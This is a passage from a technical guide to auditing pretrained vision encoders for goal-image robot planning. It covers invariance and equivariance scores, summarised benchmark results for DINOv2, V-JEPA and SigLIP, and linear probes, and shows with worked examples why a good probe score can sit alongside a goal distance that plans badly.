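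Sixty passes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, or one hand in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 passes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. A single failure among the 60 raises the limit to just under 8%. Sixty pairs may be enough for a pen on the table, but a hand needs more.

Pairs photographed at the same table are not independent, because whatever causes an error at one table will probably cause it there again. If sixty pairs came from ten tables, and all the pairs from each table gave the same result, there would be only ten independent results, and ten passes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Hristov and colleagues handle this with a bootstrap that keeps related results together, as do Sawada and Kasahara, who have 40 tasks with ten configurations each. Sawada and Kasahara draw 40 tasks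 at random, allowing repeats, keep all ten configurations of every task drawn, and recompute the result. They repeat this 4,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on which tasks were in the test. An auditor can resample tables or rooms in the same way.

Testing more factors produces more false alarms. If twenty harmless changes each have a 5% chance of looking harmful, at least one probably will. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Hristov and colleagues made six comparisons, so they used 99.17% intervals instead of 95% ones.

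The auditor should set the pass mark on some tables and check it on others, because a tolerance of a quarter of a step may seem sensible on the first few tables and fail on the next. Hristov and colleagues chose a threshold for "physically impossible" on 24 calibration scenes, then applied it unchanged to 256 new ones. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible events as impossible, including every ball that came to rest on a solid platform.

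## Invariance and equivariance scores for self-supervised encoders

The tests so far need the robot's own table, camera and goal image. Someone choosing between pretrained encoders may have none of these yet and has to start from published scores, which researchers compute on large image collections without any robot or task. Many of these scores come from work on object recognition, where an encoder should usually respond the same way to a cup in any position. A planner that has to put the cup in a particular place needs the encoder's response to change as the cup moves, so a high score for invariance to position can count against an encoder.

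### Definitions

Let $f$ be the encoder, $x$ a picture and $T$ a change to it, such as a dimmer lamp or a 90° rotation. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, call an encoder equivariant to $T$ if some map $T'$ on embeddings satisfies

$$f(T(x)) = T'(f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ is the identity, the map that leaves every embedding where it is. Then $f(T(x)) = f(x)$.

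An encoder that gives every picture a different embedding always satisfies this definition of equivariance, because $T'$ can recover the picture from its embedding, change it, and encode it again. Practical tests therefore require a simple $T'$, such as one that adds the same displacement to every embedding, multiplies every embedding by one matrix, or moves the patch vectors to new places in the grid.

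One kind of $T'$ is especially convenient for a planner. Suppose the camera has moved and the user has retaken the goal picture, so that the change affects both pictures. If $T'$ is an orthogonal matrix $A$, which only rotates or reflects the embedding space, then

$$\|Az - Az_g\| = \|z - z_g\|$$

and every Euclidean goal distance stays as it was. Other maps can be just as predictable and still alter the distances, for example by doubling one of the numbers in every embedding.

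### Scoring how far an embedding moves

The most common score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two pictures in a matched pair. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Values near 1 are easy to misread. If both embeddings have length $L$, the distance between them is $L\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, so a similarity of 0.97 still corresponds to a distance of almost $L/4$.

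*PI-Light* (2026), a paper on relighting photographs, reports similarities of 0.97 and 0.98 between DINOv2 features of the same scene under different lighting, and 0.90 when the lighting stayed the same but the texture was degraded. The paper calls the features largely invariant to lighting, but lighting changes would still add to a squared-error cost. Their mean squared errors were 0.05 and 0.08, about 20% to 30% of the 0.27 for degraded texture. The comparison covers only a handful of images.

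Raw similarity also rewards an encoder that hardly responds to anything. Bouchacourt and colleagues correct for this by comparing the cosine distance $d$ (one minus the similarity) with a baseline $b$:

$$\text{Inv} = \frac{b - d}{b}$$

The baseline is the average distance between one picture and the changed version of a different, randomly chosen picture. It uses the changed version because a strong change, such as turning off every light, can make all pictures look more alike. A score of 1 means perfect invariance, and a score of 0 means the change moves the embedding as far as swapping in an unrelated picture would.

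Here is an example with invented numbers. Encoder A maps every picture to nearly the same point, and encoder B spreads them out.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, lamp bright and dim | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| Cosine distance $d$ | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Baseline $b$, unrelated pictures | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted score | 0.20 | 0.875 |

Dimming the lamp moves A's embedding 80% as far as replacing the whole scene, even though A looks almost perfectly invariant to the lamp by raw similarity. If A sent every picture to the same point, $b$ would be zero and the score would be undefined, which would make the problem easy to detect. A good adjusted score for the lamp doesn't make B safe for planning, because B might also ignore changes that matter. If removing the mug moved B's embedding by 0.30, B would score 0.63 for that too, but a planner needs to notice a missing mug.

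Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts each direction in the embedding space separately:

$$\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

Here $d$ is the displacement and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction across many pictures. The same movement counts for more in a direction where the embeddings vary less. This also exposes encoder A, whose embeddings vary little in every direction. A cosine similarity is reported after the same rescaling.

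The rescaling can reverse the order in which changes matter to a planner. Suppose one number in the embedding has a standard deviation of 10 across pictures and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the lamp shifts the first number by 2 and the mug shifts the second by 0.5, the Mahalanobis distances are 0.2 for the lamp and 5 for the mug. But the planner uses squared distance without rescaling, and the lamp moves the embedding four times as far as the mug does.

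### Scoring the direction, and whole groups of changes

To test for equivariance, Bouchacourt and colleagues compute the displacement for each picture and check whether the displacements point the same way. They take the cosine similarity between pairs of displacements and compare it with the value after shuffling the numbers among the pictures. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, use a related score, which for displacements all taken in the same direction (from original to changed) is

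$$\kappa = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[d]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2}$$

$\kappa$ is 1 if every video's embedding moves by the same vector, and about 0.001 for random directions in the paper's test. Subtracting the average displacement from every changed embedding would reduce the average squared displacement by the fraction $\kappa$. If dimming a lamp had a $\kappa$ of 0.9, this correction would remove 90% of the average squared displacement, compared with 10% if $\kappa$ were 0.1.

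An encoder can be equivariant and still have a low $\kappa$. If the change multiplies every embedding $z$ by the same matrix $A$, the displacement is $(A - I)z$, which differs from picture to picture.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, score whole groups of changes at once. A group is a set of changes in which any two combine into another member and each has an opposite that undoes it, such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45°. For invariance, their score, the group-empirical equivariance deviation, is

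$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{|D||G|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{g \in G}\|f(gx) - \hat f(x)\|$$

where $D$ is the set of pictures, $G$ the group, $\hat f(x)$ the average embedding of $x$ over all the rotations, and $M$ the average distance between different pictures. Zero means perfect invariance. For equivariance, they compare $f(gx)$ with $g\,f(x)$, after deciding in advance how $g$ should act on the embedding, for example by rotating the grid of features along with the picture.

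They divide by $M$ because the scale of an embedding is arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by ten would make the score ten times worse without this division, even though a planner would still rank its candidates the same way. The method suits rotations and reflections better than most changes on a real table. Kvinge and colleagues note that background changes have no known group, and that colour changes have no known action on a network's hidden features. A hand entering the picture has the same problem.

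### Did training augmentations predict real invariance?

Many self-supervised methods train an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. The alterations, called augmentations, usually include cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours. The trained encoder may not ignore all of these changes.

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, measured invariance in two self-supervised encoders, MoCo-v2 and PIRL, and in a network trained on object labels. All three learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that mostly show one object each. The invariance score treats each number in the embedding as a unit that fires when it passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that a unit fires about as often as one category of object appears, then measured how reliably it kept firing when the object's appearance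 changed. The figures are averages over the ten best units for each category, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Change | Trained on labels | MoCo-v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object partly hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The self-supervised encoders did better only when part of the object was hidden, which cropping resembles. This could both help and hurt the mug robot, because a hand in front of the mug also hides part of it. The encoders did worse when the viewpoint or the direction of the light changed, which no augmentation imitated. Purushwalkam and Gupta then trained MoCo-v2 on video, matching frames and tracked regions at least 40 frames apart. Compared with ordinary training on the same videos, this raised the viewpoint score from 81.6 to 85.0 and the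 light-direction score from 82.2 to 88.3, evidently because the matched pictures contained the real changes.

These percentages overstate how invariant the encoders are, because they describe only the best units. With 25 units instead of ten, MoCo-v2's viewpoint score fell from 85.2 to 75.1. A goal distance adds up all the units, including the less invariant ones.

Ericsson and Gouk ran a cleaner experiment. They trained MoCo-v2 three times, once with only crops and flips, once with only colour changes and blur, and once with everything. On synthetic changes to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each specialised encoder was generally steadiest under its own kind of change. They then used photographs of real changes, with these rescaled cosine similarities:

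| Real change | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, 1,000 objects | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Colour temperature of the light, 250 textures | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Camera exposure | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Direction of the light, 1,000 objects | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

In the first three rows, the results match the training augmentations, and five of eight such comparisons were statistically significant. The last row shows the opposite pattern, with the encoder trained on colour changes being the least steady when the light moved. Ericsson and Gouk attribute this to the spotlight, which picks out different parts of an object as it moves in a dark room, so the object itself may appear to move. Colour augmentation therefore gives some reason to expect an encoder to stay steady when a lamp dims evenly, but little reason to expect this when someone moves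 the lamp.

Gains in one family of changes came with losses in the other. In predicting the positions of facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, embeddings from the encoder trained on colour changes explained 68% of the variation, those from the standard encoder 47%, and those from the encoder trained on crops and flips 17%. An encoder whose embeddings hardly change with viewpoint may be a poor choice for a task that depends on position, such as putting a mug on a tray.

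Bouchacourt and colleagues found that invariance depended less on augmentation than on the training pictures. They studied a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that cuts a picture into patches and compares them), both trained on ImageNet labels. Training made the networks more invariant to shifts and colour changes but less invariant to rotation. Random cropping raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, but only slightly increased its invariance to shifts and barely changed its invariance to zooming. The study tested only synthetic changes, and its standard augmentations didn't alter colour, so it can't show whether colour augmentation makes a network less sensitive to changes in a real lamp's light.

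Kvinge and colleagues tested no real lighting or viewpoint changes either. Their closest test used mirror images of 100 ImageNet pictures. The encoder from SimCLR, which is trained to represent a picture and its mirror image similarly, was clearly the most invariant. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, was less invariant, and its ranking against networks trained on labels depended on whether the score used Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. In another test, untrained networks gave more invariant final predictions than trained ones, apparently because they responded little to any input.

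*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) supports the augmentation list in theory by proving that DINO's training loss is lowest when the network's output stays the same under the colour and contrast changes used in training. But the proof assumes a perfectly trained network and covers only the output used to compute the loss, while a planner like DINO-WM uses patch vectors from an imperfectly trained network. The experiments are better evidence, and they support the list only for changes that closely resemble the augmentations.

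### Rotation and viewpoint in current encoders

*What DINO saw* (2026) tests whether the patch vectors of DINOv2, an encoder that planners use, move with the picture. The test transforms a picture, encodes it, moves the patch vectors back to their original places, and uses them to label each region with the object it shows. Accuracy, measured as overlap with the correct regions, was 0.762 on unchanged pictures and 0.760 after shifting them with wraparound at the edges. It fell to 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a 90° rotation.

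The design of a vision transformer helps explain the failure. *Eq.Bot* (2026) explains that a 90° rotation moves each patch and also rotates the pixels inside it. The patch vectors would change by a simple rule only if the network's first layer and its position codes both transformed in matching ways, and ordinary training doesn't enforce either. Most other rotations also mix pixels from neighbouring patches.

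*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) fits matrices that take DINOv2's embedding before a change and predict its embedding after the change. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of variation that the fit explains. A negative value means the fit does worse than always guessing the average.

| Change | Any matrix | Orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|---|
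| Sideways shift of 10 to 50 pixels | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Diagonal shift of 30 pixels | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| Rotation within the picture, 30° to 90° | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Rotation in depth, 30° to 90° | 0.27 to 0.36 | −0.25 to 0.02 |

Rotation in depth is the closest of these to a camera moving around the table. An orthogonal matrix explains almost none of its effect on DINOv2's embeddings, so moving the camera does not preserve all goal distances. An auditor should repeat the tests after moving the camera, even if the user has retaken the goal picture.

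Results for one set of camera angles may not extend to others. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) rendered simple shapes and fitted a readout of viewing direction to encoder features. For cylinders seen by DINOv2, the error was 1.2 degrees within the range of cameras used for fitting and 54.6 degrees outside it. For spheres, the error rose only from 2.6 to 6.8 degrees, and SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, did about as well. The readout's accuracy with new cameras therefore depended on the objects in view.

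*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled patches from one camera angle to label photographs of real objects taken from 15° to 90° away. Each new patch takes its label from the 30 most similar labelled patches. The average overlap was 0.773 for DINOv3, 0.728 for DINOv2, 0.701 for the caption-trained encoder CLIP, and 0.481 for SigLIP2. Every encoder lost accuracy fastest over the first small changes of angle, and a bumped camera would cause a change of about that size.

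Even DINOv3's result is only partly reassuring for planning. In this test, a mug patch could match a stored mug patch anywhere in the picture, but the goal distance compares patches at the same position. A camera movement can therefore raise the distance sharply while the patch vectors hardly change.

A different test reverses the ranking of DINOv2 and the SigLIP family. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated pictures of written characters and measured cosine similarity. DINOv2's similarity dropped most steeply, while SigLIP's stayed relatively high. The two tests used different SigLIP versions and different changes, since rotating a letter is not the same as walking around a sofa. The rotation test also used raw similarities with one pooled vector per picture. If SigLIP gives all characters similar embeddings, as encoder A did with its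 pictures, SigLIP's similarity would stay high even if it were not invariant to rotation. Reporting the similarity between unrelated characters would help show whether this happened.

An average over viewpoints can also hide a few bad angles. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much embeddings changed between neighbouring views, using real videos and renderings of 8,200 household objects at 5° intervals. For each of nine encoders, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, it labelled the 3% of views with the most change as unstable. Because that share is fixed, it can't be used to compare how steady the encoders are overall. The overlap between encoders was moderate (0.52 out of 1) for unstable views that hide an object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on, but only 0.12 for other unusual views. A camera angle that suits one encoder may therefore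 be unstable for another, so it is worth checking how the embedding changes when the robot's camera moves a few degrees in each direction before bolting it down.

### The V-JEPA encoders

There is less evidence on the V-JEPA video encoders. Kim and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2.1 on 1,200 clips, each paired with a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored version. For the half-speed version, $\kappa$ was 0.080 in the smaller encoder and 0.167 in the larger one. For the mirrored version, it was 0.031 and 0.074. SigLIP's values were below 0.002, about what random directions would give.

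So V-JEPA 2.1 responds to these changes in a partly shared direction. Eight example pairs were enough for the larger encoder to separate normal from half speed in 77% of new clips. But a $\kappa$ of 0.167 means that subtracting the shared displacement would leave 83% of the average squared displacement. The test contains no lamps or camera movements.

*Fovea-JEPA* (2026) cites a comparison in which V-JEPA encoders were more robust to corrupted input than other video models, and adds that their limits with fine geometric detail remain underexplored. The most direct lighting result for V-JEPA 2 still comes from Hristov and colleagues' matched videos, where its last layer responded only slightly to a change of hue. Neither result shows how moving a lamp affects V-JEPA 2-AC's goal distance.

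### From a published score to a goal distance

A score applies only to the layer it was measured on. In Hristov and colleagues' test, the same change of hue moved the features in V-JEPA 2's first layer about seven times as far as those in its last, relative to the distance between unrelated videos. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests whether encoder features can distinguish a rotated object from a different one. For one set of block-shaped objects, only layers 18 and 19 of the largest DINOv3 model contained the information needed to do this. A buyer has to know which layer the planner uses and look for a score from that layer.

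Pooling can change the result completely. Suppose a mug moves from one patch to another, and the two patch vectors swap places. The average over all patches stays the same, so a score computed on it would indicate perfect invariance to the mug's position, even though the patch-by-patch distance between the two images is greater than zero. Qiu and colleagues used a dedicated summary vector for DINOv2, a learned weighted average for SigLIP and a plain average for a third encoder, so their comparison between encoders partly reflects pooling.

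Invariance scores also depend on the choice of metric. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks built to be equivariant to rotation were more invariant than ordinary networks by Euclidean distance, but less invariant by normalised cosine similarity. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares a trained linear classifier with a simple vote among nearest neighbours for recognising actions from video embeddings. The classifier's advantage was largest for V-JEPA encoders. Their embeddings evidently contain information that plain distances capture poorly, and a planner relies on those distances.

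Most of the pictures used in published tests are web photographs, products on blank backgrounds or written characters, which look nothing like a robot's table. Kvinge and colleagues found that invariance learned from augmentation carried over only mildly to unfamiliar pictures, and they warn that apparent invariance on very different pictures may just be insensitivity. Several of these scores also divide by the distance between unrelated pictures, which sets a much easier standard than the step of task progress used earlier for the mug robot.

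Video encoders add a further mismatch because they are scored on clips, while a goal image is a single frame. Kim and colleagues encoded 32 frames at a time, and *V-JEPA 2* describes encoders pretrained on 64-frame clips. A score for reversing or slowing a clip does not apply to a goal image, which has no motion.

### What a buyer can infer

Kvinge and colleagues prove that if an encoder is exactly invariant to a change, so is anything computed from its embeddings, which here includes the goal distance and the candidate ranking. The proof requires exact invariance. Some encoders come very close for certain changes, such as the colour of the light, but even a tiny displacement of the embeddings can reorder candidates whose goal distances are nearly equal. A poor invariance score also doesn't prove that the planner will fail, because a later calculation can cancel the displacement.

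Published scores are more useful for deciding what to test first. With an encoder trained on colour changes, a buyer can expect small changes in exposure or colour to cause less trouble than a moved lamp. With DINOv2, camera turns and tilts are worth testing early if the camera might move. An encoder with unusually high invariance to viewpoint or cropping needs a check that it still registers a misplaced or half-hidden mug. None of the scores above shows whether the goal distance will rise when a hand appears under the gripper, because none of the tests adds a person to a scene where the robot should stop.

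A buyer can also ask the supplier for more detail. A cosine similarity is much easier to interpret alongside the average similarity between unrelated pictures, the layer and pooling method, and the size of each change. The raw embeddings of a few hundred matched pairs would be even more useful, because the buyer could then apply the planner's distance formula, using one picture from each pair as the goal. Anyone who can run the encoder can produce the same kind of data from photographs of the actual table.

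## Probes for single attributes, and how much of the distance each one carries

Invariance scores measure how far a scene change moves an embedding, but not whether the embedding encodes a specific attribute, such as the mug's position. An auditor can test this by training a probe, a small model that predicts one attribute from a frozen embedding. In the invented results for the mug robot, a hand under the gripper moved the embedding but left the goal distance unchanged. A probe could show whether a separate detector would find the hand in that embedding, but not whether the hand affects the planner's choice.

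### Training and scoring a probe

The auditor collects pictures with known labels, such as the mug's position in centimetres, and encodes each one. The encoder stays fixed, because further training could add information that wasn't there before. A linear probe predicts the attribute as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding:

$$\hat y = Wz + b$$

$W$ has one row of weights for each number to predict, so a position on a table needs two rows. The usual fitting method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

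$$\sum_i \|y_i - Wz_i - b\|^2 + \alpha\|W\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and the auditor sets its strength, $\alpha$, by trying several values on pictures kept out of training. Without a penalty, a linear probe on DINO-WM's grid of 75,264 numbers could fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a few thousand training pictures. Small embeddings need less data. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) trained a position probe on LeWorldModel's 192 numbers with 350 pictures.

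The test pictures should come from tables, rooms or recordings that are not in the probe's training set. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if a random split puts one in the training set and the next in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the scene.

The usual score for a numerical attribute is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

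$R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average, $\bar y$. It also depends on how widely the attribute varies. A typical error of 1.8 units gives an $R^2$ of 0.998 if the positions have a standard deviation of 40 units, but only 0.19 if the standard deviation is 2 units. The error in centimetres is therefore more useful for the mug, since the auditor can compare it with the precision the task needs. For a hand, the auditor should count misses and false alarms separately, because if 5% of the pictures contain a hand, a probe that never reports one is right 95% of the time.

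### Probing for the change itself

A probe can also be trained to predict the scene change itself. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) made 30 altered copies of every picture in ImageNet, including blurred, brightened and recoloured ones. They trained a small network to identify the alteration, if any, from a picture's embedding. Its accuracy was at least 93% with each of six encoders.

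One of the six was SimCLR, whose training encourages it to ignore cropping, blur and colour changes. The probe still recognised blur about as well from SimCLR's embeddings as from those of other encoders. It did worse on colour, labelling 45% of the pictures with one strong hue shift as unaltered. An encoder's training augmentations are therefore a poor guide to what a probe can recover.

In a harder test, Rashtchian and colleagues grouped the alterations into nine categories and kept 15 alterations out of training. With CLIP, an encoder trained on captions, the probe assigned unseen artistic styles to the right category 86% of the time. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing patches, it did so only 29% of the time, although it had been right 98% of the time on familiar alterations. An auditor who trains a hand probe on bare hands should therefore also test it on gloves and sleeves.

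This design suits matched pairs, because every picture appears with and without the change. But a probe can work with only a small, consistent difference. Suppose one number in the embedding shifts by 0.1 when the lamp dims and otherwise varies by about 0.01. The probe can detect the dimming almost perfectly, yet the shift adds only 0.01 to the squared distance between two otherwise identical scenes.

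### Position in TwoRoom

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, by Liangyu Li and colleagues, provides the clearest case of a good probe score alongside a bad goal distance. In TwoRoom, a simulated agent must reach the position shown in a goal image, sometimes through a doorway into another room. Li and colleagues trained linear position probes on 16,000 frames for each of three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel. On 4,000 other frames, the probes had an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and a typical error of 1.8 pixels. The agent only needs to get within 16 pixels of the goal, so the embedding encodes its position far more precisely than the task requires.

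The frames came from a random split, which could have inflated the score. Li and colleagues therefore refitted the probes without any of the 193 recordings that supplied start or goal pictures for a 100-case test. On those recordings, $R^2$ was still between 0.9975 and 0.9979.

Planning with the ordinary squared distance nevertheless succeeded in only 2 of 120 runs, or 1.7%. Li and colleagues then changed only the score, keeping the same encoder, world model and search procedure. They applied the probe to each predicted embedding and to the goal embedding, and ranked candidates by the distance between the two decoded positions. Success rose to 94.2%, so the predicted embeddings must have contained usable positions.

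### Splitting the distance in two

To see how much of the original distance the probe uses, let $\delta = \hat z_H - z_g$ be the difference between the predicted and goal embeddings. The probe's two rows of weights span a plane in the 192-dimensional embedding space, called the row space of $W$. This matrix projects any vector onto that plane:

$$P = W^\top (WW^\top)^{\dagger} W$$

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the two rows point in different directions. The difference then splits into $P\delta$, which lies in the plane, and $(I-P)\delta$, which is everything else. Since $P$ is symmetric and projecting twice is the same as projecting once ($P^2 = P$), the two parts are at right angles:

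$$(P\delta)\cdot\big((I-P)\delta\big) = \delta^\top (P - P^2)\,\delta = 0$$

By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the squared goal distance:

$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|P\delta\|^2 + \|(I-P)\delta\|^2$$

The decoded position depends only on the first part, because $W(I-P) = 0$. Li and colleagues found that this part made up 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance. If all 192 dimensions contributed equally, any two of them would account for $2/192$ of it, or about 1.04%.

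They also planned with each part alone, and repeated the experiment with the refitted probes:

| Score the planner minimised | 40 cases, original probe | 40 cases, refitted probe | 100 cases, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full squared distance | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Row-space part only | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Everything else | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

Each figure pools runs on all three copies of the model. Removing more than 99% of the squared distance raised the planner's success rate from almost zero to about 90%.

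A part's share of the total doesn't by itself determine its influence on the ranking, so Li and colleagues tested the ranking directly. Using one copy of the model, they scored the same 300 random action sequences per case in several ways, then calculated how far each sequence would really leave the agent from the goal by the shortest open route. The rank correlation with this true distance was 0.018 for the raw embedding distance and 0.860 for decoded position. On average, the raw distance put the best candidate almost a third of the way down the list, while decoded position put it in the top 1%. A larger search, with 1,000 candidates per round and twice as many rounds, left the success rate of raw-distance planning unchanged at 2.5% for the one copy tested.

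The 1.7% figure comes from a hard set of cases. On another 40 TwoRoom cases, also split evenly between goals in the same room and goals across the wall, the raw distance succeeded 55% of the time. In Singh's experiments with a separately trained LeWorldModel, the result depended heavily on range. For goals 25 steps away, the raw distance succeeded in 94% of cases and decoded position in 92%. For goals 100 steps away, where the raw distance has largely stopped growing with the true distance, decoded position raised success from 26% to 88%. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, it also raised success, from 14% to 70%.

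### Why the probe score gave no warning

A linear probe, like the Mahalanobis distance, can give a large weight to an embedding coordinate that hardly varies, but the planner's squared distance can't. Multiplying the same coordinate of every embedding by 10 would change the goal distance but leave an unpenalised probe's $R^2$ unchanged.

Accurate prediction doesn't determine the scale of these numbers either. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that two world models can predict equally accurately but differ in which of two goals is nearer. The proof again changes the encoder's coordinates and adjusts the world model to match.

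Block-pushing results show the same gap. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working variants of LeWorldModel. Probes for the state of the scene had an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90 in all four, but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%, so nobody could have picked out the best planner from the probe scores. The variants were trained differently, so the distance is not the only possible cause of the range in planning success.

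### Learning a different score

Decoded position suits TwoRoom because the task depends almost entirely on position. Li and colleagues wanted a score that didn't need position labels, so they trained a small network, the trajectory reachability model, to estimate how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. The planner then minimised the estimated steps to the goal. On 100 long-distance cases, this raised success from 7.0% to 96.7%. When they trained the network on shuffled step counts, success was zero, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the gain.

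The distance between decoded positions also ignores walls. A similar step-counting network in Singh's study gave a 24% larger distance for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in one room with the same straight-line separation. With this network, the agent reached 98% of the goals 100 steps away, compared with 88% using decoded position.

A learned score needs its own audit because it can fail often or do no better than the raw distance. Li and colleagues' network succeeded in 7% of cases when trained on pairs that avoided the doorway, compared with 60% when trained on a matched set with more frames from near the doorway. In block-pushing with nearby goals, the raw distance succeeded 88% of the time, and none of their learned scores beat it. If the mug robot's supplier replaces the goal distance, the auditor can reuse the matched pairs but has to recompute every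 change with the new score.

### A small share can hide a strong response

A probe's weights show how to read position from the embedding, but position may move the embedding in a quite different direction. The probe result in TwoRoom therefore doesn't establish that position accounts for less than 1% of the goal distance. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this problem for brain recordings. They call the weights a filter and the direction in which a signal moves the data a pattern. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel whatever interferes with it. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel without signal as to the channel that contains it, because the signal-free channel helps cancel noise.

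The same thing can happen with the mug and the lamp. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Moving the mug 1 cm to the right adds $(1, 0)$, and dimming the lamp by one step adds $(3, 1)$. If the mug is $p$ cm to the right of its goal and the lamp is $l$ steps dimmer than in the goal picture, then

$$\delta = p\,(1,0) + l\,(3,1) = (p + 3l,\; l)$$

A probe with weights $w = (1, -3)$ recovers the position exactly, because $w\cdot\delta = p + 3l - 3l = p$. The second weight only cancels the lamp's contribution. The row-space part of the squared distance is $(w\cdot\delta)^2/\|w\|^2 = p^2/10$.

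| Scene | $\delta$ | Squared distance | Row-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug 2 cm to the right, lamp one step dim | (5, 1) | 26 | 0.4 |
| Mug in place, lamp one step dim | (3, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Mug 2 cm to the right, lamp as in the goal | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Mug 3 cm to the left, lamp one step dim | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.9 |

In the first scene, the row space accounts for 0.4 of the squared distance of 26, or 1.5%. But moving the mug into place lowers the squared distance from 26 to 10, a drop of 62%, so the 1.5% share badly understates how much the mug's position affects the distance.

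The example also shows how planning on the full distance can fail despite that strong response. The arm can't change the lamp, so the planner minimises the distance by placing the mug 3 cm to the left of its goal, where the mug's effect on the first number cancels the lamp's. Planning on the row-space part would put the mug at its goal. So an attribute may still have a large effect on the full distance when row-space planning succeeds and full-distance planning fails.

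Position probably has a large effect in TwoRoom too. When You and colleagues encoded the agent at every reachable point, only its position changed from picture to picture, so the distances between those embeddings came from position. They suggest that the embeddings lie near a curved surface, which a straight-line distance cuts across. Li and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. From one recorded step to the next, only about 0.012% of the embedding's squared movement lay in the probe's row space, even though the agent's movement was presumably the main change in the picture. When they gave their trained step-counting network only the part of $\delta$ outside the row space, it still ranked candidates nearly as well as with all of $\delta$. The part of the embedding outside the row space evidently contains plenty of information about position, in a form that the plain distance uses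 badly.

### Measuring the direction with matched pairs

For a single attribute, Haufe and colleagues convert the filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_z$, and dividing by the variance of the probe's output:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_z w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}$$

If the mug's position and the lamp's brightness in the example each have a variance of 1 and vary independently, the formula gives $(1, 0)$, the true effect of moving the mug. If they have the same variances but a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because people use the right side of the table more in the evening, the formula gives $(2.5, 0.5)$, which includes part of the lamp's effect.

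A matched pair of images avoids this problem. The auditor moves the mug 1 cm, leaves the lamp alone and subtracts the embeddings. The result is $(1, 0)$ regardless of how the mug and lamp varied in the training pictures. The change in goal distance between the two images measures how strongly the distance responds to moving the mug. Because real embeddings can curve, the auditor should repeat this with the mug at several places on the table.

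*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) used matched pairs to compare filters and patterns in image classifiers. The pairs were made by adding a timestamp to skin photographs, brightening X-rays, and changing one body part of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, patterns matched the true displacements better than filters did, although filters were better at separating the two groups of pictures. Choosing the probe that classifies best can therefore give a worse estimate of the direction when auditing the distance.

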